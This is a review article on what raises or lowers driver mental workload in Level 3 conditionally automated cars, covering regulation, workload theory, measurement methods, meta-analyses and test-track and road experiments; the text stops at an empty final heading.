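# What drives driver mental workload in Level 3 automated vehicles: the published evidence

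## Level 3 driving and the meaning of mental workload

In Level 3 driving, or conditional automation, a car does all of the driving within set conditions, such as on a motorway in clear weather. The driver need not watch the road but must take over when the car signals. Mental workload is the share of a person's limited mental capacity that a task uses. Researchers study the two together because a Level 3 driver may have almost nothing to do for half an hour and then, within seconds, have to make sense of a traffic scene and steer through it. They want to know which features of Level 3 driving raise or lower workload, because these matter for designing warnings and for deciding what drivers can safely do while the car drives.

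The numbering comes from SAE's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), an engineering standard with six levels, from no automation (Level 0) to full automation (Level 5). CCAM Taxonomy's *Level 3* (2025), an entry in an EU-funded glossary, reproduces the formal definition. At Level 3 the system performs the entire driving task, but only inside its operational design domain, meaning the roads, speeds and weather for which its maker designed it. The person in the driving seat does not have to watch the road, but must stay awake and receptive to the system's requests to intervene and to faults elsewhere in the vehicle that affect the driving. For example, a driver who feels the suspension break is supposed to act even if no warning sounds.

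### One motorway trip, stage by stage

Before switching on the system, the driver has to check that it is ready and decide whether the moment is suitable, according to the table of roles in Simmons Wavelength's *Level of Driving Automation*. These decisions are small, but the driver makes them while still driving by hand and has to know where the system works.

Once the system is on, the commuter answers email. This is a non-driving task, meaning anything the driver does during automated driving that is not part of driving. Many papers call it a "secondary task" or NDRT. The driver must still stay awake, stay in the seat and notice a signal. Level 3 does not require drivers to watch the traffic, but some do because they distrust the system or have nothing better to do. They take on a monitoring demand, which is the mental effort of watching the road and the automation without steering.

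Twenty minutes later the car nears roadworks that its system cannot handle, and it issues a take-over request, the signal that the driver must resume control. The time between that signal and the moment the driver must be in control is the time budget. In that time the commuter has to drop the email, look up, find the wheel and pedals, work out what the surrounding cars are doing and choose a lane. Much of this effort goes into rebuilding situation awareness, which means perceiving what is around the car, understanding it and anticipating what comes next. UN Regulation 157 is the international rule for approving motorway systems of this kind. According to the text reproduced by the legal database Lexploria, the car must suspend non-driving content on its own displays as soon as it issues the request, but this does not affect a phone in the driver's hand. The car must also be able to come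 to a stop if the driver does not respond.

The driver then returns to the familiar task of manual driving, but in the middle of a situation that anyone watching the road would have seen develop. Over the whole trip, one would expect workload to be moderate, then low, then briefly very high, then moderate again, and a single figure for the trip would not show most of this variation.

At Level 2, or partial automation, the system also steers and controls speed, but the driver must watch the road at all times. SAE's *automated driving*, an early summary table, makes the human responsible for monitoring the driving environment up to Level 2. The UN rules on driver control assistance, which EUR-Lex publishes for the European Union, place such systems at Level 2 because they can perform only parts of the driving. The level describes the driver's duty and is a poor guide to how much the car can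 do. Mercedes-Benz's newest Level 2 system changes lanes, crosses junctions and responds to traffic lights in cities, according to 凤凰网's *全球L3鼻祖亲手“判死刑”！奔驰弃用L3自动驾驶* (2026), a Chinese news report. The company's Level 3 system worked only on congested motorways, in daylight and good weather, yet only the Level 2 system requires the driver to keep looking at the road.

This matters for workload because automation can raise or lower it. In *Effects of adaptive cruise control and highly automated driving on workload*, de Winter, Happee and colleagues (2014) reasoned that automation could raise workload above manual driving if the driver has to stay vigilant and keep track of the system's status, and could lower it by removing the physical and mental work of steering and using the pedals. By design, only the second effect applies at Level 3. Applying a finding from a Level 2 drive to Level 3 therefore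 requires further argument, even when the two cars drive identically.

### Level 3 on the market in late 2026

As of early December 2026, far more countries have a rule for approving Level 3 cars than have such cars on sale. The treaty record of the United Nations (2020) lists 57 parties to Regulation 157, which has been in force since January 2021. A 2022 amendment raised the maximum speed to 130 km/h and added lane changes, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2022). Approval of a car does not settle what its driver may do, because the regulation leaves rules on driver behaviour to each country, according to the text from UNECE, the UN commission responsible for it. Mercedes-Benz won German approval for its Drive Pilot system at the end of 2021 and entered Nevada and California in 2023, but neither the S-Class of January 2026 nor the revised EQS offers it, 凤凰网 reports. BMW does not offer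 its Level 3 system on the facelifted 7 Series, citing weak demand, but is still developing it, according to Padeanu (2026), in *BMW Admits People Aren't Interested In Level 3 Autonomous Driving*. Stellantis shelved its own system before selling any, according to 凤凰网's *三大车企巨头集体撤退！L3自动驾驶要凉* (2026). In China, by contrast, BYD announced on 2 December that it had a permit to test at up to 120 km/h, and one of its executives has said that commercial deployment could come in 2028, according to TechNode's *BYD secures permit for Level 3 driving tests at 120 km/h* (2026). Volkswagen is testing in Hefei and aims to deliver cars in 2027, reports Lambert (2026), in *Volkswagen gets L3 autonomous driving test permit in China, eyes 2027*. The forecast reported by Li (2026), in *China's L3 autonomous driving adoption tipped to top 35% by 2030*, looks bold given that both companies are still testing the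 technology.

### Workload as a share of capacity

In *Attention and automation*, Young and Stanton adopt a definition of workload as the proportion of a person's attentional resources that a task requires, or demand divided by capacity. If driving on a quiet motorway takes 50 of a driver's 100 units of attention, workload is 50%. It rises if heavier traffic adds demand or if the driver has less capacity. The units are imaginary, since nobody can measure demand or capacity directly.

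Longo, Wickens and colleagues (2022), in *Human Mental Workload*, sorted 68 definitions of mental workload and concluded that none is universally accepted. They also noticed that many of the definitions treat demand as a proportion of a person's capacity, and so don't clearly account for tasks that exceed it.

That case is overload, meaning workload so high that performance suffers. A take-over with two seconds to spare and a lorry alongside is a plausible example. Underload is workload so low that alertness falls. Young and Stanton consider it at least as serious as overload, and they think automation tends to produce it. Many jobs are too demanding only in exceptional circumstances, so automation mostly relieves people of work they were managing comfortably. A Level 3 driver can experience both overload and underload on the same trip.

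Between the extremes, performance is a weak guide to workload. Two tasks can differ in workload but produce equally good driving if both are within the driver's capacity, and a driver can keep performance steady by trying harder, though this causes strain. Researchers also haven't settled where overload begins. *State of science* (2015), a review in the journal *Ergonomics*, lists setting "redlines" among the field's current challenges. These are the workload levels at which operators approach or exceed the limits of tolerable performance. Without a redline, researchers can show that one kind of take-over produces more workload than another, but they have no agreed number above which to call a take-over unsafe.

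So far this section has treated capacity as a single quantity. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman described attention this way in 1973, as one finite pool, so that two tasks interfere when together they use it up. Christopher Wickens later described experiments in which people performed two tasks at once without loss, even when one became harder, which is hard to explain with a single pool. In Wickens's multiple resource theory, perceiving and thinking draw on different resources from choosing and making a response. Seeing and hearing also draw on different resources, as do spatial and verbal material. A spoken and a manual response also interfere with each other less than two manual responses do. How much two tasks interfere depends on how demanding they are and how many of these resources they share.

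Typing a message conflicts with steering because both need the driver's eyes and hands, whereas listening to a podcast needs neither. While a Level 3 system is driving, typing has no steering to interfere with. The conflict begins at the take-over request, when the driver's eyes and hands are on the message and driving suddenly requires both. If the theory is right, taking over should be easier from a podcast than from a text conversation of similar difficulty, and a driver who is reading should notice a sound more reliably than another dashboard light. Young and Stanton report some doubts about how far this reasoning applies. The theory came from laboratory experiments with two tasks at a time, it is hard to turn into quantitative predictions for a real design, and some researchers prefer the single-pool model for everyday situations in which people do more than two things at once.

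Neither account explains underload, in which people with too little to do can perform worse. If capacity stays roughly constant over a drive, a driver who has been idle for twenty minutes has nearly all of it to spare and should take over very well. Young and Stanton (2002) proposed malleable attentional resources theory, in which capacity itself shrinks when demand is low.

As a hypothetical example, suppose a take-over demands 70 units of capacity. A driver whose capacity stays constant at 100 meets it at a workload of 70%. If twenty idle minutes have shrunk that capacity to 50, the same take-over demands 140% of it, and the driver fails at a task they could have managed during manual driving. This suggests that a moderately engaging non-driving task might leave a driver better prepared than half an hour with nothing to do.

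Shrunken capacity is hard to distinguish from other possible causes of poor performance with automation. Other researchers have attributed such performance to fatigue, lapses of vigilance and misplaced trust, where trust means the driver's willingness to rely on the automation. A bored driver who has stopped trying would look much like one whose capacity has shrunk. The theory also implies that workload, as a fraction of capacity, can rise while demand stays the same. If a task takes 10 units and capacity falls from 100 to 50, workload doubles from 10% to 20%. "Low demand" and "low workload" are therefore not quite the same, and using the terms interchangeably assumes that capacity is constant.

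### Factors, measures and results

A factor changes workload, a measure estimates it, and a result follows from it. On the commuter's trip, the email is a factor, a questionnaire score after the drive is a measure, and a slow take-over is a result.

Papers often confuse these concepts, partly because the term "mental workload" is used loosely. Longo and colleagues observe that writers use it for the demands on a person, the effort of meeting those demands and the consequences of that effort. A driver may take over slowly because of high workload, because they had to put down a phone first, or because they were drowsy after a long spell of underload. An author who uses take-over time as a measure of workload will treat all of these as the same thing.

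The same activity can measure workload or add to it, depending on its purpose. In de Winter and colleagues' diagram of the driver's task, a task on an in-vehicle display is a measure. The experimenter sets it and infers workload from how well the driver does it. Reading is a separate item, which the driver takes up unprompted. If an experimenter counts taps on a screen, more taps mean lower workload because driving has left the driver more spare capacity, but taps made while writing an email are part of the load. A reader of these studies has to check who started the task and why.

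De Winter and colleagues also define workload as the outcome of the questionnaires and tests that assess the driver's experienced cost or difficulty. This suits a review that has to pool scores from other studies, and it avoids relying on unobservable quantities. But it also means that a measure can never be wrong, since workload is whatever the measure yields. Defining workload as a share of capacity separates workload from its measurement, so we can ask whether a given score reflects workload at all.

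### The NASA-TLX and the detection response task

Researchers measure workload through self-report, task performance and physiological signals such as heart rate. The NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX) is a self-report questionnaire that drivers usually fill in after a drive. It has six scales, each usually scored from 0 to 100. Five (mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, effort and frustration) run from low to high. The performance scale runs from perfect to failure, so a low score means the driver thought they had performed well.

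There are two ways to turn the six ratings into one score. The raw score is their plain average. For the weighted score, the driver also goes through all 15 possible pairs of scales and picks the one in each pair that contributed more to the workload of the task; the number of times the driver picks a scale becomes its weight. Here are invented ratings and weights for the commuter:

| Scale | Rating | Weight | Rating × weight |
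|---|---|---|---|
| Mental demand | 60 | 5 | 300 |
| Physical demand | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| Time pressure | 40 | 3 | 120 |
| Performance | 30 | 2 | 60 |
| Effort | 50 | 4 | 200 |
| Frustration | 40 | 1 | 40 |
| Total | 240 | 15 | 720 |

The raw score is 240 divided by 6, which is 40. The weighted score is 720 divided by 15, which is 48. The two scores differ by eight points for the same driver on the same trip, so readers of a paper that reports only "the NASA-TLX score" have to guess which method was used. A driver who marked 40 on every scale would also have a raw score of 40, though the experience may have been rather different. Some researchers doubt that the six scales measure a single quantity.

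To compare scores from the Rating Scale Mental Effort, a single line from 0 to 150, with those from other questionnaires, de Winter and colleagues divided them by 1.5 to convert them to a 0 to 100 range, so that a mark of 60 becomes 40. This puts the scores on the same numerical range, but it doesn't show that a 40 on one questionnaire reflects the same experience as a 40 on another.

The larger problem for Level 3 is that a rating given at the end of a trip combines every stage of it. De Winter and colleagues excluded studies from their questionnaire analysis if people used the automation for less than 75% of the driving time, because they expected long periods of manual driving to dilute the ratings. A ten-second take-over in a thirty-minute drive may likewise barely affect the rating, unless the experimenter stops to ask about the take-over alone.

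The detection response task avoids this problem by measuring workload during the drive. Every few seconds, a small light comes on in the driver's view or a small motor buzzes against the skin, and the driver presses a switch, typically one strapped to a finger. The experimenter records how long each response takes and how many signals the driver misses. Researchers interpret slower or missed responses as higher workload, reasoning that the driver's other activities have left less capacity for the signal. If a driver responds in 350 milliseconds while idle in automated mode and in 500 while composing an email, the experimenter concludes that the email raised workload and can identify the minute when it did.

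That interpretation is less secure in a Level 3 car than in a manually driven one. A driver absorbed in a screen may have capacity to spare and still miss the light because it is out of view, which is a reason to prefer the buzzer in studies where drivers read. Drowsy people also respond slowly, so slow responses late in a long automated stretch may indicate underload. The test also gives an idle driver something to do every few seconds, which may keep the driver awake in a study meant to observe sleepiness.

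## Meta-analyses comparing manual and automated driving

A meta-analysis combines the results of many studies into one estimate, so it can draw on hundreds of drivers instead of the about twenty in a typical simulator experiment. Of three meta-analyses published between 2014 and 2025, two concluded that drivers report less workload with automation than when driving manually, and the third found no significant difference. Much of the disagreement arises because the meta-analyses pooled different measures from drivers with different duties.

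### How far self-reported workload falls

De Winter and colleagues pooled 32 studies in which drivers rated their workload on the NASA-TLX or the Rating Scale Mental Effort. On a scale from 0 to 100, the mean rating was 43.5 for manual driving, 38.6 with adaptive cruise control (which keeps a distance to the car in front while the driver steers), and 22.7 for highly automated driving (in which the system steers and controls speed). Highly automated driving produced lower ratings than manual driving in all 15 studies that compared them, and adaptive cruise control did so in 22 of 24.

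These are averages of raw scores, because many of the studies had not published the standard deviations that the more usual method requires and because raw points are easier to interpret. De Winter and colleagues averaged the scores twice, once giving every study equal weight and once weighting each study by its number of participants. The weighted means were similar, at 42.9, 38.9 and 23.7.

A bigger complication is that few of the studies tested all three conditions, so the means of 43.5 and 22.7 come from partly different drivers in different simulators. The review lists each study's scores, so the comparison can be limited to the 15 studies that measured both manual and highly automated driving. Their means are 47.3 and 22.7, respectively, a gap of about 25 points instead of 21.

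The size of the effect varies across those 15 studies. Six are simulator experiments by Young and Stanton, whose drivers also compared figures on an in-vehicle display at their own pace. In these six, the mean rating fell from 61 with manual driving to 15 with high automation. In the other nine, for which the review lists no such display task, it fell from 38 to 28. The overall reduction therefore averages a large effect from one research programme with a much smaller one from the other studies. The display task is a plausible reason for the difference, because a visual task is harder to do while steering. But the six experiments also share researchers and a method, so the task may not be the whole explanation.

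Part of the reduction could also be physical, since ratings on the NASA-TLX's physical demand scale should fall when the driver is not steering. But the mean on the Rating Scale Mental Effort, which measures only effort, also fell by about half, from 35.0 to 17.3. This suggests that the reduction was not only physical, although the two sets of ratings come from different studies.

Shahini and Zahabi (2022) also concluded, from a review of 45 studies found in a March 2021 search, that drivers reported higher workload in manual driving than in partially or highly automated driving. Despite the higher workload, drivers handled critical incidents more safely when driving manually. Shahini and Zahabi also found that non-driving tasks impaired performance more on handheld devices than on mounted ones, but this does not establish that the handheld tasks produced more workload.

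### What the display tasks measure

Twelve of the studies that de Winter and colleagues pooled counted how many tasks drivers completed on an in-vehicle display. On average, drivers completed 112% as many tasks with adaptive cruise control as in manual driving, and 261% as many with high automation. Drivers completed more tasks with high automation in all nine comparisons with manual driving, but the scores ranged from about 155% to 533% of the manual score. The highest score comes from a simulator study of ten drivers. Without it, the average for high automation would be about 228%. The median of all nine is 210%.

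The 261% figure comes from visual tasks, so it doesn't measure how much mental capacity automation frees. A driver who is steering has to keep looking back at the road, which limits the time available for a display regardless of spare mental capacity. Tasks that don't need the eyes gave a different result. In one simulator experiment, 49 drivers played Twenty Questions, guessing an item by asking up to twenty yes-or-no questions, and did about as well during manual driving as during automated driving. De Winter and colleagues found no significant difference between manual and automated driving on any such task, though they had few experiments and could have missed a small effect. Multiple resource theory would predict roughly this pattern if automation mostly frees the driver's eyes and hands.

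Reaction-time results were less consistent. In two of de Winter and colleagues' own simulator experiments, drivers responded faster to arrows on the screen during highly automated driving than during manual driving (1.80 against 1.94 seconds, and 1.35 against 1.97). In an experiment by Cha, drivers took 1.73 seconds to respond to a red lamp with automation and 1.06 seconds without it. Many of Cha's drivers complained of drowsiness, even though each automated session lasted only about ten minutes.

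### Putting different measures on one scale

De Winter and colleagues described reaction times and heart rates in prose because milliseconds and heartbeats cannot be averaged with questionnaire points. Vasta and Biondi (2025), in *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement*, solved this problem by converting every result into a standardized mean change, which is the difference between the manual and automated means divided by a standard deviation, a measure of how widely scores vary.

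In Vasta and Biondi's convention, a positive standardized mean change means workload was higher in manual driving, and a negative one means it was higher with automation. For example, if drivers average 45 on the NASA-TLX in manual driving and 40 with automation, with a standard deviation of 20, the change is (45 − 40) / 20 = 0.25. If the same drivers respond to a detection response task in 500 milliseconds when driving manually and 520 with automation, with a standard deviation of 80, the change is (500 − 520) / 80 = −0.25. By the usual rule of thumb, a change of 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large.

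A standardized change depends on how much the drivers' scores varied as well as on the effect of automation. The same five-point difference would become 0.5 in a study whose standard deviation was 10.

Vasta and Biondi's review covers 41 studies and 1,482 participants, but many of these studies were only about drivers' gaze or their non-driving tasks. The workload analysis used 47 results from 26 separate groups of drivers, half of them on real roads and half in simulators. Vasta and Biondi pooled these results with a random-effects model, which assumes that the true effect varies between studies and estimates its average. The model also accounted for several results coming from the same study, so that an experiment that recorded a questionnaire, heart rate and reaction times would not count as three independent pieces of evidence.

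Each pooled change below has an interval showing the range of average effects reasonably compatible with the data. If the interval includes zero, the difference was not statistically significant.

| Results pooled | Standardized mean change | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| All workload measures | 0.039 | −0.076 to 0.154 |
| Questionnaires | 0.226 | −0.038 to 0.489 |
| Physiological measures | −0.028 | −0.171 to 0.115 |
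| Behavioural measures | −0.132 | −0.242 to −0.022 |
| Questionnaires, non-driving task in both modes | 0.578 | 0.308 to 0.847 |
| Questionnaires, no non-driving task | 0.059 | −0.262 to 0.381 |

The overall estimate of 0.039 is very close to zero. If the NASA-TLX had a standard deviation of 20 points, that estimate would amount to less than one point, and the top of the interval to about three. An average difference large enough to count as even "small" by the usual rule of thumb is therefore unlikely.

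However, that average combines measures that gave different results. Vasta and Biondi used moderator tests to check whether the effect varied with features of the studies by more than chance would explain. They found that it varied with the type of measure. They found no significant variation between road and simulator studies, or with the drivers' average age, the percentage of women, or whether the same people drove in both modes. With only 26 groups of drivers, these tests could easily have missed a real difference.

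Only behavioural measures showed a significant difference, with slightly higher workload under automation. Nine of the ten behavioural results were reaction times on the detection response task. Vasta and Biondi counted slower responses as higher workload but warn that underload may be the cause instead. In that case, the estimate of −0.132 has the wrong sign, and automation reduced workload on this measure too. Only two of the eight studies behind the estimate had individually found a significant difference. The estimate seems to be weak evidence that supervising an automated car is harder than driving manually.

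The questionnaire results varied between studies by more than chance would explain. To find out why, Vasta and Biondi compared the five studies that gave drivers a non-driving task in both modes with the twelve that gave them none. Drivers rated manual driving as clearly more demanding than automated driving when they had such a task, but rated the two about the same when they didn't. This comparison normally calls for caution, because only five studies included a task and Vasta and Biondi made the comparison only after noticing the variation. But the scores in de Winter and colleagues' review show the same pattern, with by far the largest reductions in the six Young and Stanton experiments. These are separate evidence, since they date from 2004 and 2007 and Vasta and Biondi searched only for work published since 2010. The pattern suggests that automation relieves drivers most when they are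 also trying to do something else.

Researchers may also be less likely to publish a study that finds no difference. Vasta and Biondi checked whether imprecise studies tended to produce different effects from precise ones and found a significant correlation (Kendall's tau of 0.341), which suggests such a bias. They also had to leave out non-significant results from three studies that reported too little detail. They argue that the missing results make a real overall difference even less likely. This is reasonable for the average of all measures, but the same bias would mean that the 0.578 estimate overstates the true effect.

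### Why the estimates differ

The meta-analyses disagree less when only their questionnaire results are compared. De Winter and colleagues pooled only questionnaires for their workload scores and found lower workload with automation. Vasta and Biondi's questionnaire estimate also suggests lower workload, though not significantly. Their overall result is 0.039 because it includes physiological and behavioural measures, which suggest slightly higher workload with automation.

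The driver's duties also differed. Vasta and Biondi studied Level 2, where the driver must watch the road throughout. De Winter and colleagues described the highly automated driver as someone who can let go of the wheel and stop monitoring permanently, but who must occasionally take back control after a warning. That description is close to Level 3, so the 22.7 is probably the most relevant of these estimates. Vasta and Biondi nevertheless describe the category as Levels 4 and 5, at which the car does not depend on a driver to take over when it reaches its limits. That label would make the 22.7 seem irrelevant to Level 3.

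The category of highly automated driving used by De Winter and colleagues is close to Level 3 but not identical. They included any study in which the system steered and controlled speed at the same time, which a Level 2 system also does. Two studies appear in both reviews under different labels, so the same results can support claims about either level, depending on how they are classified. De Winter and colleagues count both studies as highly automated driving, while Vasta and Biondi count them as Level 2. In the first, a simulator experiment by Damböck and colleagues, the mean rating fell from 55 with manual driving to 33 with automation. In the second, Saxby and colleagues found no difference in reported workload after 10 or 30 minutes, but lower workload with automation after 50, by which time workload had risen in the manual group and stayed about the same in the automated one.

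The two reviews also drew on different kinds of study. De Winter and colleagues accepted theses and technical reports, while Vasta and Biondi required peer review. Vasta and Biondi also excluded experiments that gave drivers a non-driving task only while the automation was on, since the task could then account for any difference. Nearly all of de Winter and colleagues' evidence came from simulators, in experiments that averaged one hour of driving including training. Among their 15 comparisons of manual and highly automated driving, the only real vehicle was a military truck in a convoy, whose drivers watched the road on screens. Vasta and Biondi found no significant difference between simulator and road, so de Winter and colleagues' larger reductions may not be due to the simulators.

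Workload may also stay the same because drivers take on other tasks. Vasta and Biondi found that drivers looked away from the road more with Level 2 automation than without it (a change of −0.513, where negative means more looking away). Drivers also took up non-driving tasks slightly more (−0.281), though this effect came mostly from three simulator groups, and the road studies alone showed no significant increase. Vasta and Biondi suggest that drivers look away and take up other tasks to counter boredom. If they are right, finding no change in workload could mean that supervising is as demanding as driving, or that supervising is easy and drivers have filled the time. The second possibility matters more at Level 3, where drivers are free to do other tasks.

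### The missing comparison for Level 3

Questionnaire evidence suggests that workload is lower during the automated part of a Level 3 trip than in manual driving, especially for a driver who would otherwise combine driving with a second task. It does not establish by how many points, and it provides little information about the take-over, the hardest few seconds for a Level 3 driver. De Winter and colleagues' figures are mostly ratings of whole drives, which combine any take-over with the rest of the drive, and 8 of their 15 comparisons of manual and highly automated driving included no critical event.

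Meta-analyses of Level 3 driving tend to address other questions. Vasta and Biondi note that Weaver and DeLucia (2018) concentrated on the transition of control between car and driver. Coyne, Ryan and colleagues (2023), in *Assessing the physiological effect of non-driving-related task performance and task modality*, pooled findings on the physiological effects of what people do while a Level 3 system is driving.

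Vasta and Biondi excluded studies that tested only Level 3 automation because the driver's duties differ at that level and because they could find only one experiment on real roads that compared manual with Level 3 driving.

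## Measurements in real vehicles: monitoring, underload and fatigue

*Fatigue and mental underload further pronounced in L3 conditionally automated driving* (Figalová, Bieg and colleagues, 2023) reports a study of 23 drivers in a prototype Volkswagen Golf on a test track near Stuttgart. Each driver took three 17-minute rides, one manual, one at Level 2 and one at Level 3, in an order that varied between drivers. The car behaved the same way in both automated rides, and only the drivers' instructions changed, to show the effect of having to monitor the system. At Level 2, drivers had to supervise the system constantly and step in if it failed. At Level 3, they knew that the car would alert them in advance if they needed to take over. The car went round a 2 km loop at 50 km/h on the straights and 20 km/h in the curves. After each ride, the drivers filled in the NASA-TLX and the Karolinska Sleepiness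 Scale, a nine-step rating of their own sleepiness.

### Level 2 and Level 3 on the same track

Drivers rated the Level 3 ride about 11 points less demanding than the Level 2 ride and 14 points less demanding than manual driving. They also rated themselves about 0.8 of a step sleepier in Level 3 than in manual driving. Brain recordings were consistent with these ratings. Compared with manual driving, the Level 3 ride produced less theta activity at the front of the head, which usually rises with mental effort, and more alpha activity, which usually rises with fatigue.

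According to the paper's abstract, sleepiness was higher in Level 3 than in both other rides, but in the results only the difference from manual driving is significant. The same is true of the brain recordings. The experiment is therefore evidence that drivers find Level 3 easier than Level 2, but there is little evidence that it makes them sleepier than Level 2 does.

The paper doesn't give the range of its score, but the 11 and 14 points are probably not on a scale from 0 to 100. *From Driver to Supervisor* (Figalová, Bieg and colleagues, 2023), a fuller account of the same experiment with 30 drivers, lists the six NASA-TLX scales separately, and the differences between manual and Level 3 driving add up to 14.5. The 14 points therefore look like a sum of six ratings. If each rating was out of 20, which is common, the 14-point reduction would be about 12 points out of 100.

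The fuller account describes the same experiment, so it isn't a replication, but it shows which results are stable. Level 3 again had the lowest workload, but the order of the other two rides changed. Manual driving scored about three points above Level 2 among the 23 drivers and slightly below it among the 30. Neither difference was significant, so the safest reading is that supervising this car felt about as demanding as driving it.

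The two automated rides differed in their instructions and in one event. About seven minutes into the Level 2 ride, a safety driver in the passenger seat triggered a fault that made the car drift slowly to the right. Six of the 30 drivers failed to notice or correct it, and the safety driver had to steer the car back. Nothing similar happened in the Level 3 ride. The fault may explain why drivers reported more frustration in Level 2 and were less satisfied with their own performance. It is a less obvious explanation for the larger differences in mental demand and effort. Drivers also rated Level 2 as more physically demanding than Level 3, although the car did the steering in both. They may have kept their hands and feet ready, or not distinguished clearly between the six scales.

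The Level 3 ride covered a rather narrow range of Level 3 driving. It included no take-over request, and drivers had no non-driving task, so they could not read or use a phone. The researchers played 630 short sounds through headphones during every ride and asked drivers to ignore them. The track had no ordinary traffic, and the car never exceeded 50 km/h. None of the drivers had used automation before, and the novelty may have kept them more alert than a regular user would be. The ride resembles the quiet middle part of the commuter's trip described earlier, except that these drivers had no email to deal with.

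The sounds tested how much spare attention drivers had. Most were beeps, but some were unexpected noises such as laughter or a helicopter. The brain responds to such a noise about a third of a second later, and researchers usually expect a larger response when a person's main task leaves more capacity free. Figalová's team therefore predicted a larger response in Level 3 than in manual driving, but it was smaller, averaging 0.92 microvolts in Level 3, 1.05 in Level 2 and 1.44 in manual driving. This could mean that Level 3 was the most demanding, which would contradict the drivers' own ratings. Figalová and colleagues suggest instead that people who are not steering attend less to what is happening outside the car, which would mean that Level 3 drivers have spare capacity but don't use it to monitor the road. They could not determine which explanation was correct.

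### Adding something else to do

In a simulator experiment on the effects of having another task, 31 professional truck drivers spent 50 minutes in each mode, with ten minutes each of no task, a spoken quiz and a quiz on a tablet. They had to press a button whenever they saw a small green rectangle appear on the road scene. In Level 2 it appeared without warning, like a silent fault. In Level 3 a sound and a blue light announced it ten seconds in advance, like a take-over request.

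The drivers rated their workload lower in Level 3, and the difference was clear during the tablet quiz. Similarly, in the meta-analyses, automation reduced drivers' workload most when they had a second task. Here the car did the driving in both modes, so the modes differed in whether the driver could safely stop watching.

Their behaviour changed much less than their ratings. During the tablet quiz in Level 2, they looked at the road only about 30% of the time, roughly nine percentage points more than in Level 3. Only two of the 31 responded to all three rectangles in that condition, although these were experienced drivers who had been explicitly told to put the rectangles first. A Level 2 driver's reported workload may therefore understate the demand of proper monitoring, because the driver may not be monitoring properly. A simulator carries no risk of a crash, though, so drivers might have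 looked up more often in a real lorry.

### Level 3 and Level 2 in real traffic

Automation may reduce workload less in traffic than on an empty track. In *Driving with and without automation on the motorway*, Várhelyi, Kaufmann and colleagues (2021) had 21 people drive a German motorway route to assess a Level 3 system that could change lanes and overtake. Figalová and colleagues report that this study found no difference in perceived workload between manual and Level 3 driving, and they attribute the discrepancy with their own result to the different setting. This is plausible, since an uneasy driver has much more to watch on a motorway. But the two experiments also used different systems and drivers, so the setting may not be the whole explanation.

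There are more road experiments with Level 2 cars, and they show in more detail what monitoring demands. In *Automated driving reduces perceived workload, but monitoring causes higher cognitive load*, Stapel, Mullakkal-Babu and Happee (2019) had eight Tesla owners and eight drivers who had never used automation drive a Tesla Model S on Dutch motorways, both manually and with Autopilot. The route included Amsterdam's busy ring road, which has frequent junctions, and a straight, quiet motorway where drivers usually ended up behind a lorry. After each drive, the drivers rated their workload on the unweighted NASA-TLX, converted here to a scale from 0 to 100. For five minutes of each drive, they also did a detection response task that required them to respond to a tone.

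| Measure | Owners, manual | Owners, automated | Novices, manual | Novices, automated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rated workload, busy road | 48 | 24 | 43 | 43 |
| Rated workload, quiet road | 32 | 10 | 30 | 25 |
| Response time, busy road (ms) | 491 | 548 | 460 | 532 |
| Response time, quiet road (ms) | 386 | 379 | 420 | 451 |

Owners rated their workload about 23 points lower with automation, while novices reported hardly any difference. On average, however, responses to the tone were 38 milliseconds slower with automation, and this effect did not differ significantly between the two groups. Slower responses are usually taken to indicate higher workload, which would mean that automation increased the owners' workload even though they rated it lower.

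The effect was small. Responses were slower with automation by 64 milliseconds on the busy road and 13 on the quiet one, though the difference between the roads narrowly missed significance. By comparison, drivers responded 240 milliseconds more slowly when talking than when silent. In reference data that Stapel and colleagues cite, manual driving slows responses by 52 milliseconds compared with not driving.

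Slow responses can also indicate underload, as they might in the detection results that Vasta and Biondi pooled. Stapel and colleagues give several reasons for rejecting that explanation of their results. Drivers did not report feeling sleepier with automation, their responses did not slow over the course of the task, and most of the slowing occurred in busy traffic, whereas underload should have its largest effect on a dull road. The third reason seems the most persuasive. The second is weaker because each automated drive lasted only about ten minutes, with questions halfway through, which left little time for boredom to build up.

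Kim, Revell and colleagues (2023), in *Partially automated driving has higher workload than manual driving*, found that even self-reported workload can rise with automation. Eight people drove three Level 2 cars on motorways and in towns, and rated automated driving as more demanding than manual driving. Workload was also higher in towns and among less experienced drivers. According to Figalová and colleagues, Kim's team's explanations include the demands of monitoring, frustration with the systems and the need to learn how to tell what the automation was doing. But all eight drivers were members of the project team, so this is weak evidence about ordinary drivers.

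An earlier road experiment by Banks and Stanton (2016) also found higher workload with automation (42%) than without it (27%). Figalová's team cite it as a study of Level 3, but Stapel's team describe the prototype as one that the driver had to supervise, which fits the result better. The drivers also had no training with the system, had to perform three sideways manoeuvres and answer an interviewer, and reported problems with the automation. Any of these could raise workload with either kind of system.

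### Why monitoring can feel easy and still use capacity

For a practised driver, staying in lane and keeping a steady distance from the car ahead are largely automatic and need little deliberate thought. According to the cognitive control hypothesis, automating these tasks should therefore free very little mental capacity. Stapel and colleagues point out that this explains why workload might stay the same with automation, but not why it would rise.

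Workload may rise because checking on the car is an extra task. In an invented example, a driver devotes 5 units of attention to steering and pedals and 30 to watching traffic. Level 2 automation removes the first 5, but the driver must still watch the traffic and also judge whether the car has detected what the driver has seen, which might take another 10. The total rises from 35 to 40, even though the driver appears to be doing less.

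The driver may not notice this increase. Steering and braking have visible results, so drivers can tell when they are working hard at them or doing them badly. Monitoring has no visible result while the car drives correctly, so a driver who has monitored poorly for ten minutes usually gets no sign of it. Stapel and colleagues draw on an older idea that people misjudge their workload when they get too little feedback on their performance. They leave open whether automation increases demand while drivers perceive a decrease, or reduces demand by less than drivers think while they give monitoring more attention than automation has freed.

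The owners' low ratings may also reflect bias. Stapel's team recruited them through a Tesla forum, and people who like their car may rate driving it as less demanding. One of the eight was the experiment's safety instructor, who had watched eight other participants before taking part. Bias could account for some of the 23 points, but not for the slower responses, which also appeared among the novices.

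At Level 3, this extra workload should affect only drivers who keep monitoring even though they don't have to. This may be one reason workload fell on the test track, where drivers could relax, but apparently did not fall on the German motorway.

### What practice changes

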